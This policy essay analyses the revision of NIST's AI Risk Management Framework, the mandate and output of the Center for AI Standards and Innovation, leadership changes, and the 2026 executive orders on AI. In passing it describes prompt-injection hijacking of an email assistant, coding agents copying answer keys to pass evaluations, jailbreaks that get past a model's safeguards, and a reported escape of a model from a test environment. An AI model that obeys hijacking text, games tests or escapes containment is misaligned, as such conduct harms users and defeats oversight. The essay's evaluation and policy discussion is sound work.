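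The argument is much weaker for the rest of the instruction. Version 1.0 contains no references to misinformation or climate change, so there are none to remove. Statistical bias is a measurable error, so a measurement agency is a natural place for guidance on it. The White House has also chosen to remove only some of the framework's values. NIST describes the framework as "rights-preserving" and acknowledges that trade-offs, such as those between privacy and accuracy, depend on the values at stake.

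Critics can object that the deletions hide recognized harms and show that the content of NIST's guidance follows politics. The first objection is strong for the profile, because NIST limited it to risks with existing empirical evidence. Information integrity and environmental impacts had therefore met that standard in July 2024, and removing them would require new evidence or at least a new standard. The same objection is fairly weak for version 1.0, since many of the passages name no particular harm and a workforce policy isn't a harm.

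Even a small edit is open to the objection that it is political, because elected officials chose which topics a technical document should leave out. NIST's independence is supposed to prevent that kind of interference. Defenders might reply, with some justification, that the 2023 text also reflected the views of the administration in office, but anyone could comment on that text before NIST finished it. The objection would be somewhat weaker if NIST published the deletions as a draft and answered the comments.

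So far the White House has interfered only by instructing that passages be deleted, and the framework itself has not changed. The deletions look like a modest loss for most developers. The precedent is more worrying, because a later White House could order the removal of guidance on security testing or shutdown in the same way.

### A new profile on the old framework

NIST has meanwhile begun to extend the framework, announcing a profile for critical infrastructure in April 2026. Under the Biden order, parts of the AI RMF were to become mandatory in that sector, but the new profile would be only advisory.

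*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page outline, gives the profile two purposes. The profile would point operators to specific ways of managing risk when they adopt AI and help them state their requirements to developers and suppliers. The second purpose could matter a good deal to small companies, since one that sells leak-detection software to a water utility may first see the profile as an attachment to a contract.

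Some of those requirements will be hard to meet. Sheh and Stanley mention explainability, fail-safe operation and deterministic behavior, where the same input always produces the same output. Deterministic behavior would be hard to achieve in many products built on language models. But the outline promises practical and measurable steps for people at any level of AI expertise, which is more than version 1.0 offers.

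The profile will use the characteristics of trustworthy AI "as defined in the NIST AI RMF", and the outline links to version 1.0. One of the seven characteristics is fairness "with harmful bias managed". The framework is under revision, but Sheh and Stanley do not mention this, and they give no timetable for the profile. On the web page for its *Concept Note*, NIST writes that the profile should offer developers and vendors "greater certainty", but that is difficult when the profile's definitions may change.

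The conflict may be small. The outline's eight examples of AI in infrastructure, such as software agents that respond to cyberattacks and robots with fail-safe controllers, are all about security, reliability, explanation or human supervision. A revision that removed only the Action Plan's three topics would leave nearly all of this intact, but one that redefined the seven characteristics would not. A developer who sells to utilities can join NIST's free mailing list for the profile, where NIST has promised to make its significant announcements.

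Like the profile, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) relies on the old text. NIST released this draft method for testing AI systems in August 2026 and justified it partly by the AI RMF's call for such testing. NIST's staff evidently still see version 1.0 as a basis for new work.

### Choosing a version during a long revision

Anyone who needs a framework today has to use version 1.0, because there is no draft of the next version. In November 2026, well into the revision, Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, matched all 72 subcategories to a separate set of controls for companies adopting AI, and found that the controls met 47 of them directly and 25 in part. If NIST keeps to the Action Plan's three topics, at least 67 of the 72 matches should still hold, even if those topics are read broadly to include bias. If NIST reorganizes or renumbers the framework, Saxton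 will have to check every match.

Nobody outside NIST can say which of these will happen, so the length of the revision is itself a problem. A company that adopts version 1.0 may have to explain to a customer why it follows a document that NIST's website marks as under revision, which is awkward, especially where a state law cites the framework. Waiting for the new version is clearly worse, because the company has no end date to plan around and its assistant is just as open to hijacking in the meantime.

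Some companies will probably adopt version 1.0 but skip the parts they expect NIST to delete. This would be a particular mistake for the seller of hiring software, because its customers are liable for discrimination under statutes that the Action Plan cannot change.

The revision may also be delaying additions to the 2024 profile. NIST promised in the profile that later versions would cover more risks as evidence built up, but as of June 2026 it listed only the original.

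A developer can limit its exposure to revisions by citing "AI RMF 1.0, January 2023" in its records and saving a copy of that version. It should also describe each safeguard in its own words next to NIST's number, so that the record of a test of the email assistant still makes sense if NIST renumbers Measure 2.7 as Measure 3.4.

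## What has the Center been told to do, and what has it published?

The text of the AI RMF has not changed since 2023, but in the summer of 2025 the Center twice received new instructions, which gave more weight to American competitiveness and barely addressed safety as a separate subject. The Center's publications changed less than its instructions. Since June 2025 it has issued several documents on how to test AI models and at least six evaluations of Chinese models. The publishing halt that news outlets reported in 2026 seems to have been much narrower than it sounded.

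### Four descriptions of the job

Under President Biden, the Center's job was to define the risks of AI and advise on how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. In March 2024, its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described a plan focused on model risks and watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that people can recognize it. The Center also talked to allied governments, partly about fair conditions for companies operating abroad, so it had some commercial aims from the start.

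In March 2025, before the Center was renamed, Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST had sent a new agreement to the Center's outside research partners. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted partners to contribute, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The agreement did not forbid anyone to study safety, but NIST used it to tell a large consortium what the government now wanted help with. A year later, the consortium had more than 290 member organizations.

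On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center's new name and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. The charge is odd because the office's guidance was voluntary. Most of the tasks he listed were familiar, such as writing guidelines, making voluntary agreements with developers, and testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. He also gave the Center the new job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. Commerce did not immediately answer when CIO Dive asked how the new agency differed from the old one.

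The AI Action Plan followed seven weeks later and named NIST in more than 25 recommended actions. It assigned several of these to the Center, including national security evaluations and research on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The plan also called for guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations. Private developers can read those guidelines too, but the White House intended them for agencies.

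By March 2026, the Center had reduced all this to five focus areas, which NIST presented to its outside advisers. The areas, none of which included the word "safety," were to support AI adoption across the economy, shape the international environment in favor of American AI, track competition with China, support the secure deployment of American AI, and protect it from adversaries.

| Subject | AISI, before 2025 | Commerce statement, June 2025 | AI Action Plan tasks for NIST and the Center, July 2025 | Focus areas, March 2026 | Change |
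| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Safety evaluations with OpenAI and Anthropic | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | National security evaluations | Not named, but the work continued | Kept |
| Guidance | Advice on reducing AI risks | Guidelines and voluntary standards | Evaluation guidelines for federal agencies | Not named, but the work continued | Kept |
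| Marking AI-made content | Watermarking | No mention | Deepfake detection for forensic examiners | No mention | Mostly dropped |
| Other governments | Cooperation with allies | Opposition to burdensome foreign rules | Advocacy in standards bodies for rules that favor innovation | An environment that favors American AI | Changed |
| Foreign models | No specific task | Threats in systems developed abroad | Censorship and propaganda in Chinese models | Competition with China | Added |
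| Wider use of AI | No specific task | "Enhance" American innovation | Faster adoption and measures of productivity | Adoption across the economy | Added |
| Protecting American AI | No specific task | No mention | Security standards for data centers | Protection from adversaries | Added |

The five focus areas are a poor guide to what the staff were doing. In the same presentation, NIST listed tests of models' abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. It also listed a task force on national security risks, which the Center leads and which has members from the Energy Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and elsewhere. Most of this work was similar to the Center's work in 2024.

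### Output since June 2025

| Date | Publication | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 30, 2025 | Evaluation of several DeepSeek models | Model evaluation |
| November 2025 (date of testing) | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking | Model evaluation |
| By March 2026 | NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks | Guidance, public draft |
| By March 2026 | Agent standards initiative | Program |
| By March 2026 | NIST AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluation | Technical report |
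| By March 2026 | NIST AI 800-4, on monitoring after deployment | Survey of practice |
| May 1, 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Model evaluation |
| July 8, 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Model evaluation |
| July 2026 | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, with the UK's AI Security Institute | Model evaluation |
| September 17, 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Model evaluation |
| Autumn 2026 | Key practices for incident readiness | Guidance |
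| November 24, 2026 | NIST SP 2400-801, on measuring uplift | Guidance, public draft |

The table leaves out blog posts and partnership agreements. It may also be missing a document or two, because the Center's own news list is incomplete. For example, the list omits the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking.

The last line of the table shows a change in numbering. The Center's earlier guidance was in the "NIST AI 800" series, but both of the AI drafts that NIST released in November 2026 are in a series called SP 2400. A developer who searches only for the next AI 800 document will probably miss them.

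### Building a test

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software gives to a model and then scores. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the Center's draft of AI 800-2 covers benchmarks for language models and agents and is meant to promote validity, transparency and reproducibility. The six-person company's hijacking test, in which an email assistant obeyed 14 of 200 hostile messages, is an automated benchmark and could lack all three qualities.

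A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. If the founders wrote all 200 messages as polite requests for invoices, they measured the assistant's resistance to one trick. They could infer little from the 7% about how the assistant would respond to instructions an attacker hid in a calendar invitation.

Transparency means reporting enough for a reader to interpret the number. The company should record which version of the base model it used, what instructions the assistant had, and what counted as obeying. If the assistant drafts the forwarding email but asks the customer before sending it, two testers could disagree about whether that is a failure and get quite different rates from the same logs.

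The company keeps the dummy mailbox, the settings and the scoring code so that the founders can run the same test again when the supplier updates the base model. Without those files, they couldn't tell whether a fall from 7% to 4% came from a better model or an easier test.

Automated scoring can also miss cheating. The Center's staff published separate research on how AI agents cheat on standardized evaluations to get higher scores. For instance, a coding agent might find the answer key among the test files and copy it, and the scoring software would record a success. The twelve-person laboratory with the coding model should therefore read a sample of the transcripts as well as the scores.

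Comments on AI 800-2 closed on March 31, 2026, and the Center seems not to have finished the document. In March, NIST described the goal of this work as guidelines "for frontier developers". But the practices in the draft don't require a frontier developer's budget, and a small company could adopt them in an afternoon.

### How much a score is worth

AI 800-3 covers what to do with evaluation results. In it, the Center argues that evaluators should state explicitly which statistical model they are using. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST distinguishes between how a system performed on the test questions and how it would perform on the larger population of questions the test represents, and that these two measures may differ and need separate calculations.

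For the email assistant, the first measure is exactly 7%. The founders care about the second, because real attackers will not send the same 200 messages. If the messages were a random sample of possible attacks, the usual 95% interval for the second measure would run from about 4% to 11%, so a company with a 10% tolerance could not be confident that the assistant had passed.

The real uncertainty is probably larger. Suppose the founders wrote 20 basic attacks, each in ten versions. An attack that works in one version will tend to work in the others, so the 200 results are not independent. With a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same attack, the 200 results carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 2% to 20%.

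The Center highlights a method for handling this, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the company would estimate

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + u

where p is the chance that the assistant obeys a message, a is the average level across all attacks, and u is how much better or worse one particular basic attack works than the average. The software estimates how widely u varies. If it varies a lot, a few attacks are doing most of the damage. The founders might find that 9 of the 14 failures came from a single attack, which would give them something specific to fix.

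ExecutiveGov noted that the benefits depend on specifying the statistical model correctly, and that simpler methods remain common. A company with no statistician can get much of the benefit by writing 200 different attacks instead of ten versions each of 20 attacks.

### Choosing a base model

The Center's evaluations of Chinese models may be its most practical output for a company that builds on open weights, although they contain no instructions for developers. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with familiar American ones. It found general abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The results on safeguards and security were mixed.

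Two later assessments contained clearer warnings. Testers from the Center and the UK's AI Security Institute found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In September, the Center judged Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. At Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the same model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic reported that its own models withstood the same attacks, but it competes with Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution. The finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak is broadly consistent with what the Center found in other Chinese models.

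A developer can act on this fairly directly. If the six-person company chose GLM-5.3 for its assistant, it should assume that the built-in refusals will fail and instead limit which files the assistant can open and which addresses it can write to. The Center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out and took nearly five weeks for GLM-5.3, so a company that switches models in the first week has to do its own testing.

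The Center's coverage is lopsided. It has published no comparable report for companies that build on an American model through a paid online service.

### Agents and monitoring

Guidance on agents is the largest gap for a company like this one. The Center's agent standards initiative aims to help people adopt agents with confidence and to make sure agents work securely and with one another. A request for information on agent security drew about 400 submissions. One of its questions was how to limit and monitor what an agent can reach in the environment where it runs, which is what the email company needs to know. NIST was planning agent security guidelines in March 2026 but seems not to have published them by early December.

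The best recent substitute is a draft catalog of attacks on machine learning systems, which another part of NIST, its cybersecurity program, released on November 9, 2026. The draft includes a new index of attacks on agents and describes ways to reduce the damage. NIST is taking comments on it until December 18 (NIST, 2026). The founders could check whether any of their 200 messages uses each attack in the index.

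AI 800-4 is a survey of current practices and difficulties in monitoring AI systems after release. The Center based it on workshops and a literature review. It may alert a company to problems it hadn't considered, but it doesn't provide a ready-made procedure.

### Uplift and incidents

The draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, matters most to developers whose models might help someone do serious harm. An uplift study usually gives the model to a randomly chosen half of a group of people and compares their results with those of the other half, whereas a benchmark tests the model alone.

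The twelve-person laboratory could recruit 40 programmers with no security training and ask them to break into a practice system. Suppose 12 of the 20 who use the model succeed, against 7 of the 20 who work without it. The difference is 25 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from about −5 to +55. After weeks of work, the laboratory still couldn't rule out zero effect. It would need several times as many participants for a clear answer, and a study on biological weapons would also raise legal and ethical problems.

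Few small developers will run such studies, but the draft could help them judge claims from the supplier of their base model. For example, a supplier might report "no significant uplift", but a study of 40 people could produce that result even if the model were dangerous. The comment period is still open, so small developers can also ask for a cheaper version.

The key practices for incident readiness concern incidents during training and evaluation, before a model has any customers. They were timely, since Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment in August and reached the open internet, according to Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. A laboratory that tests a coding agent can prepare by deciding who may cut off the agent's network access and by storing the logs where the agent can't change them.

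A NIST workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants had discussed similar topics. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on November 2 and named areas for future work, including incident readiness among model developers, evidence collection, and a clearer division of responsibilities between developers and those who deploy their models.

### What stopped in 2026

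On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told the Center to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the report, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. The Center was to keep testing models internally.

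Members of both parties objected. On June 26, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, asking them to let the Center publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). Khanna's letter followed on August 13. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported on November 8 that the Center "has stopped publishing its research".

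That is not literally true. The Center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after the reported order, and its assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 after that. In the letter complaining that officials had blocked assessment reports, Khanna cites the Kimi K3 assessment. The Center also released its draft on uplift sixteen days after the AP story, and other parts of NIST kept publishing throughout.

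The gaps between evaluations don't prove much either. Ten weeks passed between the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and the one on GLM-5.2 in July. The Center had earlier gone about five months without publishing a full model evaluation, and nobody reported an order to stop. It seems to have published no new evaluation in the eleven weeks between its GLM-5.3 report and early December, which could be a renewed pause or an ordinary lull.

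Two narrower kinds of output do seem to have stopped. One is findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The Center had earlier reported that DeepSeek's models advanced Communist Party narratives, but Khanna, citing press reports, wrote that it had left this subject out of its latest evaluations. The AI Action Plan calls for such findings, though only "as appropriate", so the omission is strange for this administration. The omission matters little to the email company, but it would matter to a developer of a news summarizer or a tutoring product.

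The other output is public assessment of named American models. The Center and its British counterpart published a joint test of one before the 2025 renaming. Since then, the Center's news list has included a post about working with leading American developers, but no full evaluation of an American model. These assessments had therefore mostly stopped a year before the reported order. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May 2026 Commerce also took down a web page describing the Center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

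Most likely, the order was aimed at American models, or officials made an exception for Chinese ones. This is a guess, because the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, but it fits Executive Order 14409. That order sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models and, as Budd noted, lets the director of the NSA decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. If the guess is right, the silence on American models could easily last.

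The Center seems to have issued no new guidance for at least six months between AI 800-4, which was out by late March 2026, and the incident practices that autumn. This longer gap drew much less attention. Nobody has reported an order to stop writing guidance, and such documents take time. Still, the gap probably hurt smaller developers more than the missing reports on American models did, because agents were spreading quickly and the promised advice on securing them had not arrived.

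### The same mission under another name?

Some supporters of AI safety work were relieved when Lutnick announced the new name in 2025. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson pointed to the focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluations and risks from both domestic and foreign models. His group wanted Congress to give the Center more resources, which is easier to request for an office with support from both parties. Two technology trade associations also welcomed the change.

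The record supports Carson on testing. The Center began work on agent hijacking in January 2025, under its old name, and later built an automated system that searches for stronger attacks by keeping and varying the ones that work. It still tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks. Its documents on benchmarks, statistics and uplift would also have fit the old institute's work.

The five focus areas support the rival view, that safety has become a lower priority relative to competitiveness. The six evaluations in the table, all of Chinese models, also support it, but less strongly than they seem to, because they contain real findings about safeguards and because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models that a small developer can download.

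The better evidence for that view is that the Center has not finished AI 800-1, which connected test results to decisions, such as delaying a release when the remaining risk is too high. Nearly everything the Center has written since June 2025 is about measurement. The twelve-person laboratory can now get decent federal advice on how to find out whether its coding model helps attackers, but it still has only a draft from January 2025 on when the results should lead it to withhold the weights.

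## Who controls the Center, and how settled is it?

Federal guidance can become unsettled without a change of president. In 2026, under the same president and commerce secretary, the Center had three heads in about three months and took its third name, and White House officials became more involved in running it. These changes do not seem to have altered any document the Center had already published. Its drafts are more vulnerable to such changes because whoever runs the Center decides whether to finish them.

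### Three heads between April and July

In April, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the Center. He was gone within days, and accounts differ on who decided he should leave. According to the department, Burns was still onboarding when it "decided to move in a different direction" and chose Chris Fall (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

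Other outlets reported that the White House pushed Burns out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites The Hill, and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gives the same reason and timing. These stories may all rely on the same few officials, so having several of them adds little confirmation.

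If Commerce changed its mind about Burns, this was just a clumsy appointment. If the White House removed him, however, it already had a veto over the job in April, months before anyone reported a change in who the staff answered to. There was a reasonable concern about Burns, who would have had to judge his former employer's models. But the Center could have kept him out of those evaluations, and the news reports don't give this conflict of interest as the reason he lost the job.

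Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned on July 20, after about three months. A Commerce official then told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Commerce's April statement called Fall the "next Director" and, at least as Mitchell quotes it, did not suggest that his term would be short, though the official may be right. Commerce has not publicly explained the resignation, according to Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

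Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, had become NIST's director on June 30. He kept that job when he took over as the Center's acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director for the Center "in the coming weeks". Nearly sixteen weeks later, on November 8, the Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that there still wasn't one.

An acting head can keep the work going, and Raman has clear authority over the Center because he heads its parent agency, NIST. But he also has to run the rest of NIST, and a temporary head probably has less reason to take on slow, contentious work such as finishing AI 800-1.

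### Toward the White House

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce and said the Center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

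More surprisingly, a senior Commerce official said in the same report that Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the Center six months earlier, around April, the same month as the events involving Burns and Fall. Commerce has an interest in this account. If it is accurate, the White House was helping to run the Center before the reported June order to pause its public evaluations, and the October plan extended an arrangement that Lutnick had started.

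Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the Center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, a looser arrangement than a transfer. The two former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the story does not name the office.

A formal transfer would normally produce a record, such as a reorganization notice or a new budget line, and neither report mentions one. So the Center is officially still part of NIST, with Raman as its head, but its senior staff may be taking instructions from people outside the department.

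The White House's own arrangements for AI have also been unsteady. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, stepped down in March, and by late July the White House had not replaced him, according to PYMNTS. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that influence was spreading to a wider group of officials, "for now". Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in early October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). That month he also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his new AI czar. A task force under Clayton has since announced compliance guidance for companies that use AI, according to Giella, so developers have another office to monitor.

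### Executive Order 14409

The clearest shift of authority away from NIST is in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2. The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order set a 60-day deadline for the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

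These agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the trusted partners who will get it early.

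The access lasts up to 30 days and ends when the developer releases the model to those other partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier outline had proposed 90 days, and that the White House had dropped a stricter version two weeks before the signing, after industry complained.

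NIST has a small part in this. The agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting "through" NIST's director, when they design the benchmark and the framework. But the NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, CISA's director and, as appropriate, others from the Pentagon. Neither Commerce nor NIST is on that list. The Center does not appear in the text.

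The executive order's reference to NIST's director was a late addition. Defense One noticed that it was missing from a draft Politico posted in May, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the final text nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22. The addition could be a small victory for NIST's technical staff or a small restraint on Lutnick, who now has to act through them.

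In July, several outlets noted that the Center was also missing from the list of agencies involved in "Gold Eagle", a White House clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. This is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks, because Executive Order 14409 assigned a clearinghouse of this kind to the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, not to Commerce, which houses the Center.

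#### How voluntary is it?

The order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, and a later clause preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. Defense One describes the order more broadly, as forbidding agencies to require licenses for AI products.

Within two weeks of the signing, Commerce Secretary Lutnick also used a different power, imposing export controls on Anthropic. Axios described the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could spread to other laboratories. Axios also linked a letter signed by Lutnick to the takedown of two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. A smaller developer is an unlikely target for such controls, but one that had built its product on either model would have had to switch to another quickly.

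| Decision | Who makes it | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the Center | Raman, as acting director | Commerce appointment, temporary |
| Directing its senior staff | Raman on paper, with Kratsios and Cairncross reportedly involved | Informal |
| Choosing the next director | Commerce, perhaps with a White House veto | Unclear since April |
| Designing the classified cyber benchmark | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, after consulting NIST and others | Executive Order 14409 |
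| Deciding which models are covered | The NSA's director | Executive Order 14409 |
| Coordinating AI policy across the government | Clayton | Trump's appointment, October 2026 |

### What an outsider can learn from a classified test

The twelve-person laboratory that plans to publish a coding model has reason to want a test of cyber ability. The order sets no minimum size for developers, so the laboratory could in principle join the framework and ask whether its model is covered.

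A yes or no answer would give a laboratory little information about its model. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and the threshold is 60. A laboratory that hears "not covered" can't tell whether its model solved 5 tasks or 59. Publishing the weights probably adds little risk of this kind if the model solved 5, but if it solved 59, someone who downloads it and fine-tunes it on security exercises might get it over the threshold within days. To tell these cases apart, the laboratory needs the score and some idea of what the tasks were, but the agencies only have to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

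The order does not make clear who decides what is appropriate. Its next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Senator Ted Budd took this to cover the sharing of results, but the phrase more naturally refers only to the designation of models. The difference may not matter much, since an intelligence agency that holds classified results will tend to prevail in decisions about them.

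A developer outside the framework learns even less. If a competitor releases a model, the developer can't conclude that the model passed, because the order sets no pass mark for release. A company may release a covered model after the government has examined it, or decline to take part. The absence of a designation doesn't show that a model is safe either, because the benchmark measures cyber ability. A low score is no evidence about biological weapons or how easily a hostile email can hijack an assistant. The six-person company with the email assistant mostly needs to know about hijacking, so even full access to the classified results might not help it.

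Outsiders also can't check whether the benchmark is good. AI 800-2, the Center's own draft on benchmarks, promotes validity, transparency and reproducibility, but nobody can judge a secret test on these without access to it. Readers of the Center's public report on GLM-5.2 could at least see which American models the Center used for comparison and decide whether the comparison was fair.

The agencies have decent reasons to keep the tasks and transcripts secret. If the tasks were public, they would end up in training data, and later models might score well because they had seen the answers. A detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out would also help attackers. But the agencies could still publish a score and a comparison with a familiar model without revealing the tasks or transcripts, and the order leaves them free to do so.

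### Executive Order 14434

On September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which rebranded AI as "Super Intelligence" in the government's vocabulary. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the order followed a White House meeting with technology executives. It applies to agencies' correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers.

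The order did not change the legal definition. As Giella quotes it, the definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Both the email assistant and a spam filter are SI under this definition.

Elsewhere, *superintelligence* usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. A small developer could easily skip a federal draft on "SI-driven uplift" because they wrongly assume that it concerns superhuman machines.

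The definition might change. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* that Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a definition of the new term for federal statute. The deadline was November 28, and Giella's account from early December still uses the old definition. Only Congress can put a new one into law. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, predicted that Congress will use "SI" only for models at or near superhuman ability. If Congress adopted a narrower meaning, developers would have to check the date of a federal document to know what it covers.

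Reuters was already using the Center's new name on October 12, thirteen days after the order. The previous name had lasted about sixteen months. The new name puts "innovation" before "standards", though that may not mean much.

Other agencies have been less consistent. The National Science Foundation, like NIST, has a page titled "Super Intelligence". Giella found that a State Department page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, opens with "Super Intelligence" but then uses "AI" four times. In an Energy Department announcement of awards for "Super Intelligence" science, the descriptions of six of the 12 Office of Science projects still used "AI". Giella nevertheless judged officials mostly compliant. They have some reason to comply, since Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to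 keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it.

#### Did the order change the document numbers?

NIST apparently has not explained why it moved its two AI drafts of November 2026 to the SP 2400 series. The order seems to have caused the move, since both drafts came out within about two months of the signing and the old prefix, "NIST AI", contained the abbreviation that agencies had to stop using.

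Alternatively, NIST may simply have wanted one series for all its AI guidance. It has used the "SP" (Special Publication) label for decades and had already put some AI guidance under it, including SP 1270 on bias and SP 800-218A on secure development. The renaming is probably at least part of the cause, but this is unconfirmed. The new numbers contain neither "AI" nor "SI", so NIST won't have to change them if a later president brings the old term back.

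### Money and staff

The Center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. That implies roughly $80 million a year for the British institute. Some accounts give the Center's figure as $55 million, but that amount covers all of NIST's AI work. If it includes the Center's money, about $45 million is left for AI work in the rest of NIST.

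If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, $10 million pays for only 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The people who can evaluate a new Chinese model are often the same people who could write guidance on securing agents. With so small a staff, a busy season of model releases could delay the guidance even if no one in the White House ordered a delay.

Staffing is harder to determine than funding. The Associated Press calls the Center tiny and mentions departures, but gives no number for either. NIST as a whole has also lost staff since 2025, which presumably makes it harder for the Center to borrow people from elsewhere in the agency. Frequent leadership changes can't help recruitment, especially after what happened to Burns, because many of the best candidates have worked at a company that could fall out with the administration.

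### Would a closer White House help or hurt?

Critics quoted by ABC News worry that politics will shape decisions about issues like cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or mute the Center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think being closer to Trump could give the Center more prominence and perhaps more money.

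The Center has always answered to a cabinet secretary, and Lutnick rewrote its job in 2025 with a press statement. The story overstates the Center's past independence by calling it an "independent" division of the Commerce Department, since the old and new arrangements are both kinds of political control.

Critics have a fair case that the new kind of control is worse. NIST's reputation depends on accurate measurements, so its director, Raman, has a professional reason to protect an awkward result. Kratsios and Cairncross are there to advance the president's policy. If the Center found a serious flaw in a model the administration wanted agencies to adopt, they would be under more pressure than Raman to keep it quiet.

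A small office inside a large department is easy to forget. Executive Order 14409, for example, leaves the Center out of the cyber benchmark, where it might have had a place if its staff worked with Cairncross every day. At least one large company, OpenAI, has asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support, though it presumably expects to get on well with a stronger Center.

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. Like the Center, that agency is part of a cabinet department. People can trust its results partly because anyone can look them up, which suggests that whether the Center publishes its results matters more than where it sits in the government.

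The best evidence of muted findings would be a staff draft that differed substantively from the published report. Comparison with the British institute, which tested Kimi K3 jointly with the Center, could also provide evidence. If the institute later reported a weakness in another model that the Center had tested for but left out of its own report, the omission would be hard to explain innocently. Timing would be weaker evidence, but it would look bad if reports on favored companies took months when the GLM-5.2 report took three weeks.

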